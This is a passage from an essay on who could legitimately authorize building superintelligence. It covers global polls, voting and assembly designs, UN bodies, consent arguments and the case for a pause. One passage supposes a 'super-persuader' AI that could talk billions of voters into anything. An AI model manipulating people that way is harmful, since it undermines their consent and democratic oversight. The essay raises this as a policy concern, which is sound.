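People are gloomier when the question is about work. A newer Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, found a similar split in its Global Dialogues, seven rounds of online questions in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 53 percent expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23 percent expected it to do harm. But 55 percent thought it would make good jobs harder to find, while 28 percent thought it would make them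 easier to find.

The same index reports that 58 percent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That could affect a vote on giving an AI system governing authority, but it may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in chatbots. Only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make the chatbots. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control.

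The Global Dialogues cover more countries than Pew does, but have too few participants in each to show much about any one of them. The Collective Intelligence Project described one round as a stratified sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. A later round on how to share AI wealth, described in the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, had 1,041 people from 64 countries. The participants also seem unusually familiar with AI. Two-thirds said they used it for emotional support at least once a month, whereas Pew found that 49 percent of Kenyans and 35 percent of Indians had never heard of it.

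### Age, sex and income

An electorate could also differ from today's in who votes within each country or how much each vote counts. Older people are generally more worried about AI. In Greece, 59 percent of adults aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. The gap in the United States was much smaller, at 54 to 47 percent. American polls on the pace of AI show the same pattern. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right speed, compared with 18 percent of older adults, though a majority of every age group thought it was advancing too fast.

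The polls show little sign that older people want superintelligence sooner, although Bostrom argued that, other things equal, they should. They may doubt that the cures will come, care more about their grandchildren, or dislike a technology they seldom use. If officials gave older people extra votes because an early launch would benefit them, many might use those votes to delay it.

Women are also more wary than men in many countries. In Britain, 47 percent of women were mainly concerned, compared with 32 percent of men. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that among registered American voters, women and people over 65 were more likely than men and people under 30 to say AI use was moving too fast. The people who build AI come largely from the part of the public most enthusiastic about it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, men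 made up 66 percent of the small group who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions, and 22 percent of that group worked in technology.

Income has a less consistent effect. Gallup found more fear of AI in wealthy countries than in poorer ones. Within the United States, however, an immediate pause until AI was proven safe was the second most popular option among households earning less than $50,000 a year, but was not in the top three among those earning more than $100,000. Poor people in a rich country may expect to lose their jobs to AI, while people in poorer countries may hope it will provide medical care and teaching. Giving more weight to the worst-off could therefore make an electorate more cautious if it covered one rich country, but less cautious if it covered the world.

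### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in a question can change these numbers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 percent chose "too quickly" in February 2026, almost the same share as in AP-NORC's poll. But Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, and 19 percent called the pace about right, compared with 27 percent in AP-NORC's poll. In early May, a differently worded YouGov question found 71 percent saying AI was moving too fast.

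The alternatives that a poll offers matter more. In the same weeks as the Future of Life Institute's poll, Ipsos surveyed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google. Fifty-eight percent preferred advancing science through AI innovation, and 41 percent preferred using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Google could cite this result to support innovation and the institute could cite its own to support a halt, but the two are compatible, because Google's respondents chose between advancing science and protecting industries, and their question did not mention catastrophe.

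Some answers are hard to take literally. Between 22 and 24 percent of the institute's respondents rated each risk of superhuman AI, including human extinction, as a bad reason not to develop it. A few may have meant that, but others may have misread the negative wording and meant that extinction would be bad. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

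Respondents also had not heard opposing arguments at length or discussed them with anyone, whereas members of a deliberative assembly would have done both. More knowledge might change their views. In the institute's poll, 79 percent of the people who knew most about current AI thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who knew least. But the better-informed group was also older and better educated, so the difference may not be due to knowledge.

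People who worry about AI would not necessarily vote to stop it. About half of the Americans in AP-NORC's survey said that promoting technological innovation should be a high priority. In a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, but most people did not rank it among their top concerns, and many would presumably choose a candidate based on other issues.

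Even perfect agreement in the polls would not give anyone the authority to act, because the respondents did not choose anyone to act for them, and pollsters did not tell them that their answers would bind billions of others. Polls can still weaken a company's claim to be doing what the public wants. For example, a company racing to build superhuman AI can hardly claim that the public wants this when only 5 percent of Americans in the institute's poll wanted it as quickly as possible.

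## What a worldwide electorate could look like

Polls can show what people in many countries think about AI, but an electorate also has to reach a decision, and enough of its members have to accept that decision for anyone to act on it. Skeptics doubt that humanity could do this, even if every person has a strong claim to a say.

### Could humanity decide as a group?

In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) separate the question of who should belong to a demos from whether those people could govern themselves. For example, the people of Iraq may have been the right group to decide their country's future after the 2003 invasion, but at first they were too divided to do so. List and Koenig-Archibugi think all of humanity is a plausible demos for global issues, because those issues affect everyone. By their test, a group could govern itself if, with suitable democratic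 institutions, it could form preferences on the issue and act on them much as a well-functioning state does. Those institutions don't have to exist yet, but people must have a feasible way to create them.

A group passes the test only if its majority preferences are coherent, meaning they don't form a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. List and Koenig-Archibugi show how a cycle could arise over climate policy, and the same could happen with superintelligence. Suppose the world's voters fall into three groups of equal size.

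| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Ban it forever | Wait until it is safe | Build it now |
| Hopeful | Wait until it is safe | Build it now | Ban it forever |
| Competitive | Build it now | Ban it forever | Wait until it is safe |

The competitive voters want their own country to build first. They like a temporary pause least, because they expect rivals to cheat during it. Two of the three groups prefer a ban to a pause, two prefer a pause to building, and two prefer building to a ban. No option therefore has a majority against both of the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If voters first choose between a ban and a pause, the ban wins and then loses to building. If they first choose between building and a ban, building wins and then loses to a pause.

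List and Koenig-Archibugi think this danger is smaller than it looks. Circles become likely in large groups if every possible ranking is equally common, but even slight departures from this can make them much rarer. Researchers have found surprisingly few in practice. However, List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no cross-border studies, and pollsters seldom ask questions that would reveal a circle.

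A group also needs enough cohesion to carry out what it decides. If the competitive voters outnumbered the other two groups combined, the circle would disappear and building would win every vote. But the three groups would still be as far apart as before, and might find it no easier to act together. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest that agreeing on what the dispute is about matters more than agreeing on the answer. If everyone saw superintelligence as a question of how much risk to accept, the options would line up from a ban through waiting to building, and nobody would rank waiting last. The median voter's favorite would then beat or tie every alternative. The competitive voters rank waiting last because they are thinking about national power instead.

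List and Koenig-Archibugi use the International Criminal Court as their example of positions moving closer together. When governments began negotiating over the court in the 1990s, one group wanted it to be strong and independent, another wanted it to answer to the UN Security Council, and a third wanted a weak court or none. The groups' likely rankings of these options formed a circle. Officials, legal experts and campaigners discussed the court at length over several years, and supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards. In July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute much of this convergence to deliberation, and conclude that a global demos no longer seems completely unattainable on some issues.

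This is encouraging, but it is evidence about diplomats more than about populations, and List and Koenig-Archibugi admit that governments are doubtful stand-ins for their citizens. The process also took seven years from the UN's request for a draft treaty, and the United States, China and Russia have never joined the court. Still, the lack of a global demos today is a weak reason to rule out one forming later. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini considers four readings of the claim that global democracy is impossible or undesirable without a global demos, and finds none decisive.

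### Counting people and counting states

A worldwide decision could take several forms, which differ in who takes part, who chooses the question, how votes count and who enforces the result.

| Design | Who takes part | Who sets the question | What it takes to win | Who enforces the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World referendum | Every adult | A body that someone must first create | A majority of voters | National governments |
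| Vote of states | Governments | Governments | A majority of states | National governments |
| Double majority | Every adult, grouped by state | Probably governments | A majority of voters and a majority of states | National governments |
| Assembly chosen by lot | A random sample of humanity | The organizers or the assembly itself | A majority of members | Whoever has agreed to follow it |
| Linked national decisions | Each country's voters or legislature | Negotiators | Approval by enough countries | Each country on its own territory |

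How votes are counted can reverse a result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the world's only three states, with 100, 10 and 10 voters, are voting on a treaty to ban superintelligence. In the large state 60 percent oppose the ban, and in each small state 60 percent favor it.

| Voters | For the ban | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Large state | 40 | 60 |
| First small state | 6 | 4 |
| Second small state | 6 | 4 |
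| All people | 52 | 68 |
| All states | 2 | 1 |

The ban fails with 52 votes out of 120 if each person counts equally, but passes by two to one if each state does.

The two principles examined earlier both favor counting people rather than states, because they base the claim to a say on what happens to a person, not on which state she lives in. Counting states prevents large countries from outvoting small ones through population alone, but it gives people very unequal influence. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 inhabitants and India about 1.5 billion, and each has one vote in the UN General Assembly.

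One compromise is to require both majorities, as Switzerland does for changes to its constitution, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In the example, the ban fails under this rule, so companies may go ahead. If the organizers had instead asked whether to license companies to build superintelligence, the same people would have voted 68 to 52 in favor, and the states would have rejected it by two to one. The license would have failed too, and companies would have had to stop. The outcome under a double majority can therefore depend entirely on what happens when a proposal fails, which somebody has to settle before the vote.

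Linked national decisions need the fewest new institutions. Each country decides by its own procedure, and the agreement takes effect once enough others have approved it. The hard part is choosing which countries must approve it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has still not come into force, because all 44 listed countries with nuclear technology must ratify it. The United States and China are among those that have not. A similar rule for AI would give both countries a veto. Without such a rule, the agreement could start without the countries where most AI development happens, and companies in member countries could move to countries that had not joined. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists such jurisdictional arbitrage among the obstacles to deciding who should steer AI.

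### An assembly independent of labs and governments

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued for several years that randomly chosen citizens should help govern AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) placed the idea in a tradition that includes New England town meetings and Indian village assemblies. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also proposed adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one, according to an article from Democracy Without Borders.

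Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), after Amodei and Altman had both called for pacing AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of labs and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that executives cannot simply agree to slow down, because Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other the lead.

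Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only if he stops trusting the others. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. The hunters need assurance rather than coercion. For AI, Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness every side finds credible. Amodei and Altman had promised outside evaluators close access to their systems, but evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government.

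Assurance can work by making a government more confident that its rival will slow down too. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a government values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 4, and slowing down alone at 0. If it sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will slow down, slowing down has an expected value of 3, so it races. At 50 percent, the expected value is 5, so it slows down. Inspectors and a trusted witness could raise its estimate above the 40 percent threshold.

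But suppose the government assigns a value of 12 to a lead over a rival that has held back. Racing is then the better choice however much it trusts the rival, and no witness can change that. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." That sounds more like the second government than the first. Landemore and Tang could answer that he is mistaken about his own country's interests, since they think a lead might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. If they are right, he needs to be persuaded of the danger before assurance can help.

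### Selection and authorization

An assembly chosen by lot would resemble the population it was drawn from. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects arguments for such assemblies with what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which a small body represents a large one by resembling it. With perfectly random selection, an assembly of 1,000 people would have about 180 members from India and 41 from the United States. It would also reflect the world's opinions fairly well. If 55 percent of humanity favored a ban, the chance that most members opposed it would be less than 1 in 1,000. If only 52 percent favored it, the chance would be about 1 in 10.

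However, an assembly can resemble the world's people without being authorized to decide for them. A friend may know exactly which house a woman would choose, but he has no right to sign the contract for her. The resemblance also weakens over time, because members who have spent months hearing evidence may no longer think like the people at home. Supporters can say that the members think as everyone else would after hearing the same evidence. That is a good reason to take their advice, but other people have still not given them the right to decide.

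An assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot from the whole world would give everyone an equal chance of selection, about 1 in 8 million. This is a real form of equality, but a lottery for world dictator would also provide it, and the people who lost would have no more say than they have now.

Selection by lot can be combined with authorization from another source. People accept jury verdicts partly because elected legislatures have given juries a defined task. Similarly, voters or their legislatures could set up an AI assembly and define what it may decide, or they could vote on its proposals afterwards. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests suitable tasks, including setting limits on what officials may do in an emergency and later reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could also write the question for a world referendum, which would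 take that power away from governments and companies.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on democracy and AI has focused too much on random selection and deliberation and too little on lasting publics. This warning is useful here because a temporary assembly disbands once it has finished, so people who dislike its decision have nobody to remove from office.

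### A constitution drafted with AI models

Landemore would prefer a global in-person process but doubts there is time for one. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with the companies whose AI products already reach a large part of humanity. OpenAI and Meta have each reported about a billion monthly users of their AI products, and Google has reported more than 900 million. These companies could use their best models to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and then to turn the answers into a global constitution for AI.

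The work would proceed in three tiers. First, a consultation through the models would produce an interim draft within months, with results broken down by region so that a worldwide average did not hide disagreements. Next, people would discuss the draft online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct what the models had written. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referenda where possible, would send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. If AI advanced too quickly for the later tiers, the interim draft would still be available.

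A worldwide electorate has partial precedents. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. These examples show that companies can collect opinions on a large scale, but neither company gave participants the power to bind it.

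Landemore acknowledges weaknesses. Even a billion users are only about 12 percent of humanity, and they may not be typical of the rest. She cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. A model that summarized the world's answers might skew them toward the values in its own answers. Using several models in dialogue would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models. She also appeals to companies in China, without which the consultation would probably miss most Chinese people.

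She answers the charge that an unrepresentative draft would lack legitimacy by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a good defense of an interim text that people can revise, but it would be a poor defense of using the text to approve something irreversible. Women could later win the vote under constitutions that had excluded them, but people left out of a decision to build a superintelligence might have no chance to correct it.

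The constitution would not have the force of law. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court can enforce. So in its early tiers the plan is closer to a very large consultation than to an electorate. Referenda in the final tier could add some authorization, provided governments agreed beforehand to act on the results.

### Speed, wisdom and persuasion

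In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) focus on what governing superintelligence would require rather than on designing an electorate. They argue that, whatever the reader's ideology, any way of governing it would need more of several things than ordinary politics does, including wisdom and technical understanding, rules that can adapt to new circumstances, and the ability to make and carry out global decisions quickly.

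Most of the designs above would be slow to reach decisions. Treaties take years to negotiate, and nobody has ever held a world referendum. But Bostrom and colleagues allow for slowing AI development until such methods can keep up. Supporters of a worldwide electorate therefore have a reason to favor a slowdown, even if they would eventually vote to build transformative AI.

Bostrom and colleagues also want everyone exposed to the risk to share in the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so fairness requires that she get some of the gains if all goes well. That could be affordable. They estimate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of it could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. But the girl could receive this money even if neither she nor anyone representing her had any say in the project.

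They raise a problem for any vote held after AI has become very capable. If there were a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, consent would no longer show that a deal was acceptable. They suggest that people might need AI advisers of their own to protect them. In a world referendum, a company or government with a super-persuader could try to persuade billions of voters at once. An assembly of 1,000 would be easier to supply with independent advisers, but the company or government would need to win over only 501 people. This is an argument for holding the important votes early, before anyone has such a system.

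### What the United Nations has set up

The UN now has two bodies for AI, and neither is an electorate. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and its members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The members come from many parts of the world, but not in proportion to population. For example, IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members from the United States and one from Saint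 Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people.

The panel's main power is to publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its members serve from February 2026 to February 2029. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance.

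The Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chair, is a forum for discussion and cannot forbid a company to build or release anything. Some campaigners want ordinary people to take part in it. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several ways to organize such deliberation. One combined a core assembly, chosen by lot from many countries, with community assemblies that people would organize for themselves.

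These bodies could give a future electorate a common account of the evidence. The panel is well placed to do this because its members do not answer to any one company. But people will learn about the risks from its reports without gaining any say in whether to accept them.

### Censorship and false counts

Most of humanity lives under governments that Nord and colleagues classify as autocracies. Many of these people cannot freely read criticism of their government's AI policy or campaign against that policy. A worldwide vote would have to include them without letting their rulers control their votes.

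Suppose the large state in the earlier example is an autocracy, and 60 of its 100 voters favor the ban. Together with the 12 supporters in the small states, they make a majority of 72 out of 120. But the government announces that all 100 voted against, and the ban fails by 108 to 12. Counting states instead of people would limit the damage, because the government could falsify only one vote out of three, but it would also let the ruler decide that vote without falsifying anything.

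Excluding people who live in autocracies would punish them for having bad governments. A better rule might be to count votes only where independent observers could watch the campaign and the count, while reserving a place for everyone else. But a decision to build transformative AI would still affect the people left out. An assembly chosen by lot has some advantages, since members could meet abroad and vote in secret. However, the organizers would need a way to find members without government help, and those with families at home might not feel free to speak. Online consultations have a similar weakness, because people who suspect that the police can read their answers may not answer honestly.

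### Majorities, minorities and the unborn

A free and honest vote could still oppress minorities, and the danger is greatest when nobody can reverse the decision. Suppose a majority votes to give a single worldwide system rules based on the beliefs of the largest religions. A double majority would protect small states from large ones, but it would do little for minorities scattered across many states and outnumbered in each. They would need rights that no vote could remove, or systems whose rules could differ from place to place.

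Requiring a two-thirds majority to build superintelligence would let a minority protect itself from the risk, while requiring one to stop it would let a minority impose the risk on everyone. It seems reasonable to apply the requirement to whichever choice is harder to undo, which will usually be building. Patients who expect to die before a delay ends would object that waiting is irreversible for them.

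An assembly could also reserve seats for future people, but those people could never dismiss the members who represented them. If 100 of 1,000 members represented future people and voted together, they could defeat a proposal that 55 percent of the other members supported, so the main dispute might be over who appointed them. They could not defeat proposals this way if they had the right to speak and to delay a decision, but not to vote. The organizers could also choose them by lot, so that no company or government picked them.

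### Enforcement against the states with the computers

Every design relies on national governments to carry out the result, and a few of those governments have most of the power over AI. Even a lopsided vote can therefore change little. The United States lost the vote on something as mild as appointing experts to the UN panel by 117 to 2, and it kept as much control over its companies as before. The alternative is a democratic world state. Song rejects it, while Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, examines whether it would be feasible and desirable. But creating one would require the strongest states to give up their power to it.

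Landemore hopes governments would cooperate with a global constitution because those that refused could lose access to joint safety research and to favorable arrangements for chips and computing power. This threat works best against countries that lack these. Europe would have good reason to join, since it has only 5 percent of the world's computing power, according to an essay she cites. The United States has far less to fear from a group whose members depend on its technology.

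Other countries have some leverage. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines they need. If the countries in the supply chain agreed to follow a worldwide decision, they could refuse to supply anyone who defied it. That would slow the growth of computing power but would not shut down existing data centers, and the United States could retaliate.

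Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects to starting with Washington and its allies and adding the rest of the world later, though this may seem realistic. It argues that institutions formed this way would organize the transition for their members and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences. But an agreement that included everyone except the governments with the computing power would also leave its members dealing largely with the consequences of other governments' decisions.

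The strongest states might agree more readily to a binding worldwide vote before they know who will win. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or when. They also think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling nobody's. Under that uncertainty, sharing power insures each state against ending up with none. A government that expects to win has less reason to share, so agreement becomes harder to reach as one country pulls further ahead.

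## What may be done before a legitimate electorate exists

No existing electorate could authorize superintelligence on behalf of humanity, and companies are unlikely to wait for one to form. Some critics think companies must wait, because nobody may risk other people's lives without asking them. Others reply that hardly any important decision has met that standard, and that people would also die because of the delay.

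### The argument from consent

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) attributes to prominent researchers the view that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Rost cites Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

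In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, consent hardly matters, since no majority could give a company permission to kill the people who voted against it. Consent matters most when the danger is serious but uncertain and the possible gains are large, because reasonable people could then either accept the gamble or refuse it.

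Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closer to an argument from consent. He thinks superintelligence would be uncontrollable if companies built it now, but accepts that people might one day choose to build it. He wants "humanity as a whole" to make that decision deliberately, and objects to letting a race between companies and nations settle it by default. Truthdig more bluntly calls building without people's permission a form of tyranny. Its example is a fertilizer company in Toronto that announces its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company without asking whether the fertilizer was any good.

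One can put the argument in four steps:

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone alive to a substantial chance of death or of permanently losing control over their future.
2. Nobody may expose other people to such a chance without their consent, except to protect them from something at least as bad.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. So nobody may build superintelligence yet, unless the exception applies.

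The third step is hard to deny. Using a chatbot is not consent, any more than buying aspirin is consent to whatever the drug company does next. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Aguirre said in 2025 that no developer had been asking humanity whether this was acceptable, and that his institute had asked. But the institute had polled only Americans. Defenders of building AI mostly dispute the first two steps, or claim the exception by saying that AI will protect people from disease or from a more reckless developer.

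### Asking the public first

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of that day, and over 133,000 by April 2026, according to Rost.

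The second condition is unusual. Aviation regulators check whether a new airliner is safe, but they don't ask whether the public wants it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense and only required adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition better than the second, because the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that a system was safe but most people still didn't want it.

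The one-sentence statement does not specify which public must buy in, how strongly, or who would judge whether it had. If American support were enough, 4 percent of humanity could lift the prohibition for everyone. Buy-in is also closer to approval than to authorization, and a good advertising campaign might produce it. If nobody ever agrees on how to measure buy-in, the prohibition becomes permanent, although it was meant to be conditional.

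In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that the public should decide whether it wants AGI at all. They complain that debate has skipped this question and concentrated on guardrails, meaning rules that limit harm. They consider it self-evidently undemocratic for private companies to pursue AGI on their own, and doubt that any board of directors could represent everyone whose life it would change. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to.

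They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still decides which questions to ask, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will influence its agenda more than a consultation does. So they think the public must explicitly agree first.

Lazar and Pascal write about "democratic publics" and "We, the People", but these terms don't resolve the boundary problem of who should get to decide. If Americans voted to build transformative AI and Canadians voted against it, Canadians would still face the danger.

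### The risks of ordinary life

Everyone imposes some risk on others without asking. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 1 person in 7,000, and pedestrians never agreed to this risk. If the argument from consent ruled out all such risks, nobody could drive, so it has to apply only to risks that are too large or unfair in some other way.

Superintelligence may well be too risky to build without universal consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* reports that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. That is roughly 70 times the chance of dying in traffic over ten years, which is about 1 in 700. But people who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 could fairly compare building superintelligence to driving, and would probably think it needs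 regulation rather than universal consent.

Traffic also differs in kind from AI. Most people endangered by traffic also travel by road or buy goods that came by truck, so they benefit from what puts them at risk. Builders of AI could say the same if they shared the benefits with everyone. But voters can lower the speed limit after a year with too many deaths, while no one would be left to tighten the rules on AI if it caused human extinction.

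### What counts as permission

"Consent" could mean that everyone agrees, that a majority does, or only that nobody objects. Unanimous consent protects each person completely but also gives each person a veto. Suppose each of 8.3 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agreed would still be about 1 in 4,000, so requiring unanimity would amount to a ban.

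To compare the standards, imagine a world of 100 people. When asked whether to build superintelligence now, 30 say yes, 20 say no, and 50 give no answer, many because they have never heard of it. Suppose the 30 oppose a pause and the 20 support one.

| Standard | Building (30 for, 20 against) | Pausing (20 for, 30 against) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | Fails | Fails |
| A majority of all 100 agree | Fails | Fails |
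| A majority of those who answer agree | Passes | Fails |
| Nobody objects | Fails | Fails |

Under three of the four standards, neither building transformative AI nor pausing has permission, yet one of them will happen anyway. Anyone who rejects building because it lacks unanimous consent must explain why a pause may go ahead without it.

Requiring unanimous consent counts silence as refusal, while requiring only that nobody objects counts it as agreement. If the 20 opponents stopped answering, building would pass the second test even though 70 people had never agreed to it. Lazar and Pascal demand an explicit decision, which rules out counting silence as agreement. That seems right, because people who have not heard of superintelligence cannot have accepted it. Companies can't rely on silence in any case, since the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence have objected publicly.

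A majority is the only one of these standards that a real electorate is likely to meet, but it requires a vote, and nobody is in a position to hold one.

### Foundings that left people out

Americans faced a version of this problem in the 1780s. Under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, every state had to agree to any amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal blocked a tax on imports that Congress badly needed. The framers of the present Constitution abandoned that rule and let the new text take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it. Most Americans now accept the Constitution, even though enslaved people, almost all women and many poor men had no part in the decision.

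Even if a founding can become legitimate later, it does not follow that the builders of superintelligence may begin without a mandate and earn one afterwards. Later acceptance of the Constitution did not give its founders a right they had lacked. Keeping people enslaved under it did not become permissible because their descendants eventually won the vote. And as with Landemore's interim constitution, the comparison fails for a decision that nobody could later correct.

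### Choosing the default

People need a way to choose what happens before a legitimate electorate can vote. At present, companies keep building transformative AI by default because the law does not forbid it. An alternative is to choose whichever course leaves more of the decision to a later electorate. That would usually favor a pause, since building is harder to undo than pausing.

Patients who would die waiting still have a strong objection. In the same essay that calls for a slower pace, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die every year, or 0.75 percent of humanity. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than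 0.75 percentage points.

If the first year of a pause cut that chance from 10 to 7 percent, it would save an expected 249 million lives and lose 62 million. If the fifth year cut it only from 2 to 1.9 percent, it would save 8.3 million and lose another 62 million. This calculation counts only people now alive and values their lives equally, although they would not all gain equally from faster AI development. A pause therefore seems to be worth most at the beginning, and only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are finally capable enough for researchers to learn from them how AI systems go wrong.

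The calculation shows that concern for the sick is compatible with a temporary pause, and that a pause should not continue simply because nobody has arranged a vote. It is not authority for anyone to act on those conclusions.

### If others will build anyway

A company may argue that stopping would not protect anyone from the risk. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many organizations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters as well as whether they do.

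Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a reckless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. The careful company lowers the risk by 5 percentage points by staying ahead, so it could claim the exception for protecting people from something worse. This argument is respectable, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and the argument leaves out the company's effect on its rivals. If the competition made the reckless company hurry, that might add 6 points of risk, more than the careful company removed by leading.

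The argument also depends on the rivals' refusal to stop. If all of them stopped, the risk from building would fall to zero, and the careful company would no longer be protecting anyone. A company that builds only because others would should therefore publicly commit to stopping when they do, in terms that others can hold it to.

### Does a pause need permission too?

A company can stop its own work without the public's permission, and a national government already has the authority to stop companies on its territory.

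A worldwide ban is harder to justify. Countries can bind themselves by signing a treaty, but inspecting or threatening countries that have not signed means claiming authority over people who never granted it. Supporters can answer that such enforcement is self-defense, since people may stop a neighbor from storing explosives without asking the whole street to vote. Like the case for letting democracies lead, this answer holds only if the danger is real and there is no safer response.

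People disagree about how much a ban would require. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and might fail even then. Aguirre thinks governments could stop it by capping computing power and enforcing the caps through the few companies that control the supply of specialized chips. The proposed international agreement could postpone superintelligence for decades. According to its text, this would forgo benefits and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course does.

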